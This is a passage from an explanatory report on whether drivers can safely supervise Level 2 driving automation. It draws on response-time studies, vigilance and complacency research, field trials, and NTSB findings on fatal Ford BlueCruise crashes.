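In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested controllability on the road for the carmaker BMW. They recruited 20 drivers in Phoenix, Arizona. Eight used partial automation several times a month and 12 had never used it. A trained safety driver sat in the passenger seat with hidden switches and a second set of pedals.

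The participants thought they were trying a hands-free system, but the car was using BMW's ordinary lane keeping with the hands-on check turned off. They drove at roughly 105 to 113 km/h. The safety driver made the car drift towards the right-hand shoulder twice on each drive. The first drift came with a loud, urgent warning, and the second came with no warning. The safety driver caused a drift only when the participant was attentive and no other vehicle was close.

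The 18 drivers with usable video responded 0.42 to 1.44 seconds after the car began to move sideways. Drivers responded significantly faster with a warning than without one. The drift without a warning always came second, when participants had already practised once, so the test may understate how much slower people are without a warning.

All the drivers steered back, and nobody crashed or came close. Witt and colleagues conclude that attentive drivers can control such errors. However, several cars crossed the lane marking with one wheel, which was harmless only because the shoulder was clear. Some drivers steered back so strongly that the safety driver in the passenger seat had to help stabilise the car, and owners would not have that help. Witt and colleagues still counted those cases as controlled, though they might have been failures under a stricter criterion.

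Eighteen successes in 18 show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 85 per cent of attentive drivers could control a similar drift. This result does not cover inattentive drivers, because the researchers excluded inattention by design.

With the gentlest build-up in the table above, a car swerving at the ISO limit would be 6 cm off course when the fastest driver responded and about 2 m off course when the slowest did. The real cars seem to have moved less than that, so their drifts were probably gentler than ISO allows. People may notice a violent swerve sooner than a slow drift, which would help the slower drivers.

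Afterwards, eight of the 18 told interviewers that the system was responsible for the driving, and four believed it would always warn them early if they had to intervene. All eight had still grabbed the wheel quickly when the car drifted. A drift is easy to notice because the driver feels and sees the car move.

### When the software fails to act

Limits on steering and braking restrict what the software does, but they can't make it take an action it has failed to take. If it does not brake for a stopped truck, it sends no excessive command for the panda to block, and the car continues at a steady speed, within every limit.

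Driver-assistance systems are known to fail to respond to some hazards. ISO does not generally require adaptive cruise control to respond to stationary or slow-moving vehicles, as long as the owner's manual tells the driver about this limit. In *Limitations*, comma.ai warns that openpilot may not respond correctly to a stationary vehicle in its lane, including one that appears when the car in front moves aside. It also lists cross traffic, pedestrians and traffic lights among the things that can keep the system from working properly.

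At 108 km/h, a car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs about 129 m to stop, while a driver braking at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m. If the software normally starts to brake 129 m from a stopped truck and this time does not, the driver has about 2.4 seconds to notice and start braking hard. That is longer than the driver gets after a swerve, but there is no signal when the 2.4 seconds begin, so the driver has to know when the car should have started braking and realise that it hasn't.

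comma.ai's answer is the claim mentioned earlier, that doing nothing is always safe at Level 2. The company tells drivers never to rely on the car to take or maintain an action. They may rely only on it not to do things like jerk the wheel or keep acting after they have pressed the brake.

When a component fails or the software is unsure, it makes sense for the software to stop sending commands and leave the car to the driver, who would have had to steer and brake in an ordinary car anyway. But doing nothing is not always safe. If the software stops steering in a bend that requires 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration and the wheels straighten at once, the car leaves its path exactly as it would in the worst swerve on a straight road, and is 1 m off course after 0.8 seconds. ISO requires lane keeping systems to fade out smoothly when they go into standby, which would be unnecessary if doing nothing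 were always safe. comma.ai has also asked developers who adapt openpilot to new cars to make sure that drivers have at least a second to react if the steering cuts out in a turn.

The limits themselves cause some failures to steer or brake enough. According to *Limitations*, openpilot may be unable to follow sharp curves because comma.ai restricts its steering torque, and it may not stop in time when it needs to brake abruptly because comma.ai restricts its deceleration. A stricter limit gives the driver more time to respond to a wrong command but leaves the software less able to do what an emergency requires. The best limit therefore depends on whether the software more often brakes hard unnecessarily or fails to brake hard when it should.

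A second system, automatic emergency braking, can ease this trade-off for braking. UNECE Regulation 171 requires every car with an approved Level 2 system to have it, and the Level 2 system may not suppress it. The regulation also permits harder braking than usual when safety requires it. Emergency braking will prevent some of the crashes that an omission would cause, but it must recognise the obstacle, and it helps little when a car runs a red light before anyone has entered the junction.

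### Whether city driving is compatible with such limits

City driving requires much larger steering movements than highway driving. At 108 km/h, a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² takes the car round a curve with a radius of 300 m. At 20 km/h, the same acceleration takes it round a curve with a radius of about 10 m, roughly that of a turn at a junction. The front wheels have to turn about thirty times as far for the tighter curve. No fixed limit on steering angle would suit both settings, because a limit that allowed the turn at the junction would also let the car swerve off the highway.

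A city system could still keep within the limit on lateral acceleration if it slowed down enough for each turn, but Tesla's European evidence asked for permission to exceed the limit in UN Regulation 171. A higher limit may help a car swerve around a fallen cyclist, for example, but each increase shortens the time a driver has to correct a mistaken swerve. If a car accelerates sideways at 5 m/s² from the first instant, it is 1 m off course after 0.6 seconds.

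Even within the existing limit, the driver has less room for error in a city. A car passing a cyclist with 1.5 m to spare can close that gap in one second if it accelerates sideways at 3 m/s². On a highway with an empty shoulder, the same swerve might injure nobody.

Many dangerous errors in city driving can occur without a strong command. A car that pulls out from a stop sign at 2 m/s², openpilot's limit in 2018, is 4 m into the junction after two seconds. The driver can stop it at any moment, and the manoeuvre feels normal. It is dangerous only because another car is coming, which a processor that checks the size of commands cannot detect.

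A developer could try to make the limits depend on the situation, allowing a sharp left turn at a clear junction and blocking it when there is oncoming traffic. UNECE lists determining the type of road and the behaviour of other road users among the ways a manufacturer may achieve controllability. But a processor that applied such limits would need data on the car's location and surroundings. If that data came from the same neural network that chose the turn, a failure to detect an oncoming car could both cause the turn and prevent the processor from blocking it. A second, independent set of sensors and software would reduce that risk, but the developer would then have to show that it could detect traffic reliably, which is much harder than checking a number against a fixed limit.

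## How long drivers need to respond, and errors that leave less time

If the software steers as hard as the ISO limits allow, the driver has about a second to start steering back. Whether that is enough depends on the driver's response time. Response time is measured from when the problem becomes visible to the driver's first corrective action. The time available is measured from the same moment to the last point when a correction can still prevent the crash. In the miss-rate formula, T is the share of errors for which even an attentive driver's response time is longer than the time available.

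### The steps of a response

To correct an error, the driver has to see what the car is doing, recognise it as an error, decide what to do and move a hand or foot. The car then takes a moment to change course or slow down. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports how long most of these steps took in a driving simulator. Participants travelled 8.7 km along a country road while a Level 2 system steered without a mistake. They then reached a bend that the system could not follow at their speed, because its lateral acceleration was limited to 3 m/s². The car ran wide into the oncoming lane as another car approached.

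Of the 32 participants, 31 had left the system on, and all 31 crossed the centre line.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| From the wheel touching the centre line to the first movement of the hands | 0.37 s |
| From that movement to the start of steering | 0.44 s |
| From the start of steering to the largest turn of the wheel | 0.65 s |

The total is about 1.5 seconds. The same steps usually take 0.6 to 1.2 seconds when something urgent surprises a person driving by hand. Much of the difference comes from reaching for the wheel, because 29 of the 31 drivers had their hands in their laps. The system allowed this for up to 15 seconds at a time.

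It is hard to measure how long drivers take to recognise an error, because it may look like normal driving at first. Timing in this experiment started at the centre line because the drivers said they realised they had to act when the car was close to the line or crossing it. The figures therefore exclude any time they spent watching the car run wide before that.

In ordinary driving, moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.15 to 0.3 seconds, but a supervisor's foot may be resting on the floor. Deciding what to do can take much longer. Koopman puts the best-case response at a fraction of a second, but thinks that responding to a complex situation that requires thought can easily take tens of seconds.

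### What the takeover experiments found

Most research on response times concerns takeovers, in which a person resumes driving after a warning or a critical event. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition tested. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which doesn't directly measure how much individual drivers differed.

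Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers do not always take over as fast as they can. In the slowest case they had a 60-second countdown, and drivers with time to spare often check their mirrors or adjust their seat first.

Many of the studies tested two conditions on otherwise similar drives, which gives a better idea of what makes people slower or faster.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
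|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 s slower |
| Having had the eyes closed (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Getting a warning, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Being able to anticipate the warning (few studies) | 0.54 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |

These studies are an imperfect guide to supervised driving. Drivers received a warning in 486 of the 520 cases, but a silent failure gives none. In 458 cases the automation was at Level 3 or above, where the driver doesn't have to watch the road. Comparisons within the same study show that people respond more slowly without a warning. Across studies, average response times were slightly shorter in the 34 cases without a warning (2.40 seconds against 2.75), probably because most of those experiments used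 Level 2 systems and their participants were already watching the road.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates these effects. For an urgent situation at Level 2 with no warning and no other traffic to consider, its coefficients give an average response time of about 1.8 seconds for a driver with nothing else to do and about 2.5 seconds for a driver looking at a device in their hand.

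Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators, and drivers may respond faster on real roads. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a generally applicable takeover time. It cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers and calculates an average of 1.14 seconds for them. Averages for the individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

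A safety argument cannot rely on any of these averages, because the crashes come from the slow responses. Takeover times are skewed to the right, meaning some people take far longer than the average but nobody can be far quicker. Liang and colleagues warn that a time budget based on the mean leaves slower drivers at risk. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer averages also had a wider spread. They caution against using their results to estimate how likely a crash is, and their averages leave out people who never responded.

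Choosing drivers who respond quickly would remove only part of the variation in response times. In the simulator experiment behind *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, about 61 per cent of the predicted variability came from the same person responding differently on different occasions, and about 35 per cent from differences between people.

### Two time budgets

In the first example, a car travelling at 120 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle that its software has not recognised. If the software normally brakes at 3.5 m/s², it has to start braking 159 m away to stop in time. A driver braking at 8 m/s² can wait until the gap is 69 m. The error becomes visible when the car passes the 159 m point without slowing down, and the driver then has 2.7 seconds to start braking hard.

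In the second example, the software swerves towards an oncoming car on a straight road. Two cars 1.9 m wide, each in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, pass 1.6 m apart. Just before they meet, the software steers towards the other car as hard as the ISO limits permit. A driver who steers back equally hard has to begin within 0.7 seconds to avoid a collision, or within 1.0 second if the sideways acceleration builds up gradually. Steering back twice as hard would give the driver only about a tenth of a second more.

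The model's averages of 1.8 and 2.5 seconds can serve as the time drivers need on the motorway. An earlier simulator experiment by Shen and colleagues, which *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* summarises, is a closer match for the swerve. In it, a sudden crosswind pushed the car into the oncoming lane on a straight road. People supervising a Level 2 system took an average of 1.27 seconds to steer (standard deviation 0.61), compared with 0.69 seconds (standard deviation 0.30) for people who were steering themselves.

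Estimating how many drivers respond too late also requires a distribution of response times. The last column of the table is based on an assumed lognormal distribution, a right-skewed curve that suits response times. For the motorway, the assumed standard deviation is 40 per cent of the mean. In the urgent experiments that Liang and colleagues list, it ranges from about 25 to 60 per cent.

| Event | Driver | Time available | Average response time | Estimated share too late |
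|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a stationary vehicle at 120 km/h | Watching the road | 2.7 s | 1.8 s | 11% |
| No braking for a stationary vehicle at 120 km/h | Looking at a device in the hand | 2.7 s | 2.5 s | 36% |
| Swerve towards an oncoming car | Supervising | 0.7–1.0 s | 1.3 s | 60–84% |
| Gust of wind with the same effect | Steering by hand | 0.7–1.0 s | 0.7 s | 13–37% |

On the motorway, both average response times are shorter than the time available, so based on the averages alone, even the driver with the phone would stop in time.

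The estimates are rough. With a narrower or wider spread of response times between drivers, the share of watching drivers who respond too late would be anywhere from 4 to 16 per cent, instead of 11 per cent. If supervisors averaged the 1.14 seconds found in real cars, only about 1 per cent would be too late. Some late drivers could also steer round the stationary vehicle if the next lane were free. But the calculation ignores the time brakes take to reach full force, and a driver who brakes only half a second too late hits the vehicle at about 59 km/h.

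If 11 per cent of drivers' responses come too late, software that made only this kind of error would have to make it less often than about once every 95,000 km to match human drivers on police-reported crashes. For only one response in 1,000 to be late, the driver would need about 5.5 seconds, so the error would have to be visible about 250 m before the stationary vehicle.

Fog or glare can shorten the time available. If the driver cannot see the stationary vehicle until it is 100 m away, only 0.9 seconds remain, and by the same estimate more than nine in ten watching drivers would respond too late. Drivers don't seem to make up for poor visibility by responding faster. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study with 30 participants, visibility had no significant effect on takeover time, which averaged 3.12 seconds. A careful driver would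 slow down in fog, but a driver supervising software has to recognise that it is going too fast before a hazard appears.

In the bend experiment, the participants' car crossed the centre line when an oncoming car was 2.75 seconds away. Participants took an average of 1.91 seconds to return to their own lane, with a standard deviation of 0.37 seconds. With that spread, only 1 or 2 per cent of drivers would still have been in the wrong lane when the cars met. If the oncoming car had been a second closer, about two-thirds would have been.

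### Limitations and misbehaviours

Drivers can prepare for some errors but not others. Koopman distinguishes between limitations and misbehaviours. A limitation is a predictable, evident boundary of what the system does, which the driver understands and can handle comfortably. If a system never attempts to detect traffic lights, the driver soon learns to brake at every red one. The driver then has a long time to respond, because they can start preparing as soon as the light comes into view.

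Many stated limitations are less useful than this. Koopman's example is a system that recognises vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones, a distinction an ordinary driver might find hard to appreciate. A driver warned only that the system "might not detect all traffic lights" does not know what to look for. Koopman considers a car that stops at most lights arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because a driver whose car never tries to stop at lights will not be confused about the limitation. Where a limitation is a matter of degree, such as the point at which haze becomes fog, he wants the car to detect it and hand over control in an orderly way.

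Misbehaviours are actions by the driving software that an ordinary driver cannot reasonably correct, such as swerving, accelerating or braking too suddenly for the driver to respond. Koopman regards these as design defects and argues that nobody should blame supervisors for lacking superhuman reflexes.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page in the Model S owner's manual, lists situations in which the driver may need to intervene, including construction zones, debris, unprotected turns across fast traffic, and narrow roads with oncoming cars. Drivers can learn to be wary of these, but Tesla says the list covers only a fraction of the possibilities and that the car can "suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal and straight-forward". It tells drivers to stay alert to anticipate the need for a correction as early as possible.

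That advice is little help with a swerve in normal conditions, because the driver has no visible warning before the car starts to swerve. Keeping both hands on the wheel saves a few tenths of a second. That may be enough for a mild swerve beside an empty shoulder, but most supervisors could not correct the swerve towards an oncoming car in the table in time. If that swerve can happen, a driver who has read the manual's warning knows about the danger but has no way to prevent it. The developer would have to make such swerves extremely rare or physically limit them.

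### Crashes in which the warning came late

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, China, with its Level 2 system engaged. Roadworks had closed part of the road ahead. According to the log that Xiaomi published after the crash, the system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow the car. The driver took over about a second later, braking and steering. The car hit a concrete barrier at roughly 97 km/h, two to four seconds after the warning, and the three people inside died.

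A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 65 m to stop from 116 km/h. If the impact came two seconds after the warning, the barrier was only about 60 m away when the warning sounded, so even an instant response could not have stopped the car in time. If it came after four seconds, the driver had about 1.7 seconds to start braking at full force. The driver took over within a second, which is faster than the average in most simulator studies, but the car still hit the barrier. Someone watching the road might have seen the roadworks before the software did and had more time to respond, depending on the lighting and the signs.

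In the United States, NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's system leaves drivers enough time to respond when sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduces visibility. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reports of crashes. In 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, which means it had found enough to suggest that the safety problem may be real and significant. By then the investigation covered nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles.

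NHTSA found that the system failed to detect the reduced visibility and did not alert drivers until just before impact. In several crashes it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla told the agency that a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes. NHTSA was not convinced that updates had fixed the problem, since failures had occurred both before and after them. Tesla also acknowledged that limits in its data may have led to underreporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

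The analysis was still open when Land Line reported on it, and NHTSA had not concluded that the cars have a defect. It can end with the agency closing the case or, if the agency finds a defect, with a recall or other required action. The nine crashes also cannot show how often drivers corrected the same error in time, because they leave out the many occasions when no crash occurred.

The case shows how hard it can be to classify an error. Tesla discloses in its manual that low light, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade the system's performance, so poor visibility is a known limitation. But the driver has to judge when the glare has become too strong for the cameras, and cannot see what the software has failed to detect. An alert just before impact comes too late to help with that judgement. If the car had detected the poor visibility early and prompted the driver to take over, the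 driver could have been steering and braking well before reaching the vehicle ahead.

### Drivers who act before the error is complete

The time budgets above assume that the driver waits for the software to make an error. Defenders of supervision can reply that attentive drivers who see roadworks or a cyclist ahead, and suspect that the car will handle it badly, cover the brake or take over early. If so, many dangerous errors never happen, and in others the driver has already seen and recognised the hazard and decided how to respond by the time the car goes wrong.

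Research on expectation supports part of this reply. Zhang and colleagues found a half-second difference when drivers could anticipate a takeover request. A German review of 160 sources on manual driving put braking response times at about 0.7 seconds for drivers who strongly expected to brake and 1.0 to 1.5 seconds for drivers who were surprised. A car at motorway speed travels about 17 m in half a second.

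*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* reports the best results for supervisors. Twenty people supervised a simulated car on short bends, where the automation began to drift off course without warning. They had their hands loosely on the wheel and knew they had to keep the car on the road. The car left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25 per cent. A model fitted to the results predicts that about 1.3 per cent of responses would come too late if the car would leave its lane within two seconds. The predicted share rises to 4.4 per cent if the driver also has to listen for particular letters in a spoken sequence.

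These drivers, however, had good reason to expect a failure. Every 15-second trial contained a drift, however slight, and each person completed 192 trials, at about 29 km/h and with no other traffic. The paper treats its predictions as a best case. To estimate the effect of surprise, it adds one second to the response time, roughly the difference that Zhang and colleagues found between a first takeover and a second. It then predicts that the car will leave its lane in more than 75 per cent of failures, both on a typical motorway bend and on a typical rural one. The extra second is an assumption, but its effect shows how much the good result depends on drivers expecting a failure.

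In the country-road experiment, the system worked perfectly until the bend, where the car crossed the line. Participants could see the bend and the oncoming car before that happened, but only one of the 32 was already steering by hand, and that person had little confidence in such systems generally. The other 31 waited, even though half of the participants had read an information sheet describing the system's limits. However, the researchers had told participants to use the system, and people may take more care on a real road, where a mistake could kill them.

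None of this shows how often owners take over early in traffic. Early takeovers seem most likely where the driver can see a reason to take over, such as a construction zone, or where the same car has failed before. They seem least likely when the software has handled a situation correctly hundreds of times, or when it swerves on a clear, straight road.

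## How attention declines when the software rarely fails

A in the miss-rate formula is the share of dangerous errors that occur while the supervisor is inattentive. It depends on how well people can monitor a system that almost never requires them to intervene. Psychologists began measuring this ability during the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock and Bainbridge's ironies

Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before he started missing them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank dial, one small step each second. The pointer jumped two steps at once 12 times each half hour, at irregular intervals, and the watcher had to press a key each time. A session lasted two hours.

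In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that watchers missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. The miss rate then levelled off, reaching 28 per cent in the last half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. It largely disappeared when watchers rested every other half hour, or when Mackworth told them after each jump whether they had caught it.

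Drivers supervising good software rarely get feedback on their attention. If weeks pass without a dangerous error, inattentive drivers have no way of learning that they would have missed one.

This decline is too small to explain how better software could cause more harm. The miss rate rose about 1.8-fold over two hours, so software that became twice as reliable would more than offset this. In the earlier example where harm doubled, the miss rate rose twentyfold. The comparison is rough because Mackworth's jumps were faint and came every two and a half minutes on average, while a dangerous software error may be obvious but come once a month. His watchers also had nothing else to do, whereas a driver can pick up a phone.

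Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), citing Mackworth, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so an automatic alarm has to do it. When the software in a supervised car fails without triggering an alarm, the driver is left with the task that Bainbridge considered impossible.

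She also pointed out that operators lose their manual control skills when they stop practising, and that they are most likely to need those skills when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators of the most successful automation get the least practice, so they may need the most training. Carmakers don't require people who buy supervised driving systems to have any special training.

*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers who study automation in aviation and military operations, applies this reasoning to Level 2. It argues that engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the driver, whether or not a person could do it. The driver has too little to do for long periods and then far too much in an emergency. This is a reasonable prediction from cockpits and control rooms, but driving differs from both, so studies of people in cars are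 a better test.

### Fatigue, boredom and learned trust

Drivers become inattentive for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Fatigue comes from lack of sleep or long effort, and sleep or a break helps. It affects people in ordinary cars too, but automation appears to make it worse. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) cites evidence from earlier work that driving automation increases drowsiness.

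Boredom can affect a well-rested driver within minutes, because an uneventful task leaves the mind free to wander. It is less clear that Level 2 driving gives people too little to do. Halin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi that found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and Level 2 driving. Vasta and Biondi suggest that workload may fall only for drivers used to the automation, or on long drives.

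Learned trust builds up over days or months of good performance. Automation complacency is the reduced checking that follows when people have found a system reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (1993). In two experiments, 40 people flew a simple simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. Participants were supposed to catch the faults the system missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose system's reliability stayed constant caught far fewer missed faults than people whose system alternated between good and bad performance. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught the missed faults very efficiently.

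That last result suggests that complacency is partly a choice about where to look. The participants could monitor the gauges well, but they gave their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more. A driver who answers a message while the car steers itself well is making a similar choice. It usually does no harm, which makes the habit hard to break. Rest does not correct this inattention, which can begin in the first minute of a journey if the driver trusts the car.

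### What drivers do over weeks and months

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have filmed people using these systems in daily life. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. The other ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with only adaptive cruise control.

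At first, the Volvo drivers behaved much the same with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also about 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on as when driving manually.

In September 2024, IIHS published results from 29 volunteers who used a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. While using Pilot Assist, they spent more than 30 per cent of the time doing something other than driving. They generally did this more as they gained experience, although some did it from the beginning.

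In *Finding Windows of Opportunity* (2025), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 people for a month as they drove a Tesla Model 3. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's older system, meant mainly for highways. The drivers received 3,858 reminders to put their hands on the wheel, or one every 3.2 miles. About half of the reminders came when a hand was already on the wheel but not moving it enough for the car to detect it.

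After the first week, the rate at which reminders escalated to more urgent warnings fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had mainly learned how long they could wait before responding, rather than to pay more attention. They increasingly looked away and did other things around the time of a reminder, and resumed these activities sooner once it stopped.

Better steering may also reduce drivers' attention. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes another four-week trial by Reagan and colleagues. Drivers did considerably more secondary tasks with later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with earlier systems from the same carmaker.

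Drivers also look away for longer. In *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (2021), Morando, Gershon and colleagues examined 290 occasions on which Tesla owners switched Autopilot off and drove on manually. With Autopilot on, 22 per cent of glances at things unrelated to driving lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4 per cent after it was switched off. Drivers did not compensate by watching the road for longer between glances.

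A two-second glance takes up much of the time a driver has to respond to many errors. In the earlier example of a car that fails to brake for a stationary vehicle at 120 km/h, the driver has 2.7 seconds to start braking. A driver who has just begun a two-second glance at the screen has 0.7 seconds left after looking up. Long glances may also slow the driver's response. According to NTSB, Horrey and Wickens's simulator study of manual driving presented hazards just after people looked back at the road. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, people took an average of 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and did not crash.

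None of these field studies counted missed errors, so they do not provide a value for A. Their samples were small, and the participants knew about the cameras, which probably made them behave better than usual.

Comparisons between automated and manual driving have another weakness, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. In a simulator study with 29 drivers, Halin and colleagues found that people used adaptive cruise control less of the time in dense traffic and roadworks. People look away more on easy roads in any car, so if they use automation mostly on those roads, the road conditions may explain some of the extra glances. This is less of a problem for the changes over four weeks, unless people also began using the systems on easier roads during that time.

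Survey answers are consistent with the video. NTSB cites an IIHS survey in which owners of cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while using their system than while driving manually, and believed that doing so was safer with the system on. Depending on the manufacturer, 12 to 52 per cent were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The differences suggest that a system's design and marketing affect how much people trust it, though the manufacturers may also attract different kinds of buyer.

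### The MIT study that found vigilant drivers

Fridman and colleagues at MIT reached a more favourable conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They installed cameras in about twenty ordinary owners' Teslas to record the driver's face, the instruments and the road ahead. The cars covered about 323,000 miles, with Autopilot on for about 112,000 of them (34.8 per cent).

The researchers then reviewed almost 19,000 Autopilot disengagements. They picked out situations they called tricky, in which failing to intervene might have led to harm, and judged from the video whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. They called the ability to do either "functional vigilance". It is a more relevant measure than glances, because a driver can look away safely on an empty road and still be watching when a problem arises.

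Fridman and colleagues concluded that the drivers used Autopilot heavily yet kept a relatively high degree of functional vigilance. This is the best evidence from real roads that complacency is not inevitable. It also supports the previous section's reply that attentive drivers often take over before an error is complete.

The finding is compatible with the longer glances that Morando and colleagues measured using data from the same MIT research programme. Owners may look away more overall but still watch at the junctions and merges where they expect trouble. Fridman and colleagues suggest that their drivers had learned Autopilot's limits from experience. The drivers had many chances to do so, because with these early versions of the software a tricky situation led to a takeover roughly every nine miles, or every nine minutes at 60 mph.

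Koopman and Osyk expect supervision to work fairly well when failures come that often, so the study does not test their claim about what happens when failures become rare.

The way the researchers selected situations also favours a good result, because they started from disengagements, and most disengagements happen because a driver has noticed something. If Autopilot drifted towards a barrier and corrected itself while the driver was reading a message, there was no disengagement, so the lapse did not count against the driver.

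The sample was also too small to show much about crashes. Drivers with the average American rate of police-reported crashes would have about an 81 per cent chance of covering 112,000 miles without one. Drivers who crashed five times as often would still have about a 35 per cent chance. The paper cautions that the results may not apply to other drivers or other versions of Autopilot, and that a crash analysis would need far more data. The participants had bought an expensive new technology early and agreed to be filmed using it, so they may have been more interested in how it behaved than later buyers are.

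### Google's trial with its own employees

Google had tried supervised driving with people outside its engineering team several years earlier and abandoned it as a consumer product. In 2012, the company considered its highway software good enough to lend to employees for their commutes. It told the volunteers that the technology was at an early stage, that they had to watch the road at all times, and that cameras in the car would record them.

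Recordings of volunteers in Google's self-driving cars showed that many soon stopped watching the road. In a public report in 2015, Google described a volunteer who turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone while the car was travelling at 65 mph. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or used their phones, and that one had fallen asleep. He called the findings "pretty scary" and said that within days of the volunteer falling asleep, the company decided to work only on cars that need no human driver. He added that people who had stopped watching found it hard to take over because they had lost track of their surroundings.

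Google has not published how many volunteers behaved this way or how often, and the story suits a company that sells driverless rides. But the volunteers were employees who knew their employer was filming them, and car owners have less reason to behave well. Google also acted against its short-term interest when it gave up a product it could have sold years before its driverless taxis were ready.

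### Two fatal crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, eight days apart. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways while a camera checks where the driver is looking. On 31 March 2026, NTSB (2026) announced that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes.

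Neither car braked or steered to avoid the vehicle ahead. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down at speeds above 65 mph for a stationary vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving, because it feared sudden braking for bridges and signs. The owner's manual does not mention this. Ford also did not expect that generation of automatic emergency braking to recognise a stationary vehicle reliably at such speeds at night. Both failures gave the driver little or no warning. In one crash, the car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, and the NTSB could not establish whether it sounded.

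#### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9.48 pm, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on a lit, straight and nearly empty motorway. He had bought his Ford new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. It was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, and the Honda's driver died.

The table combines the data the NTSB recovered from the car with a calculation of the last moment the driver could have stopped by braking at 8 m/s².

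| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 s | The car warns the driver to look at the road |
| About 12 s | The Honda comes into the line of sight, about 400 m ahead |
| 8 s | The car warns the driver again, after at least 5 seconds of looking away |
| 5.0–3.6 s | He looks at the central screen |
| 3.6–3.2 s | He looks at the road |
| 3.2–1.6 s | He looks at the screen |
| About 2.1 s | Last moment at which hard braking could stop the car in time |
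| 1.6–1.2 s | He looks at the road |
| 1.2–0.2 s | He looks at the screen |
| 0.2–0 s | He looks at the road |

The driver had about ten seconds in which braking could have prevented the crash, far longer than any of the time budgets in the previous section. He was looking away for the first four seconds, and in the last three he looked at the road for 0.4 seconds. At night, a driver needs longer than that to judge that a vehicle ahead is standing still, because the main clue is that it slowly appears larger. A woman driving ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

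The driver told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. He later told Ford that he might have glanced at the screen but was "definitely paying attention to the road". Police saw no sign of intoxication, and NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. NTSB gave the probable cause as his failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. The software's inability to detect the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

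#### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

At 3.16 am, a 23-year-old woman was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a limit of 45 mph. Her Ford hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a disabled Toyota, and both men died.

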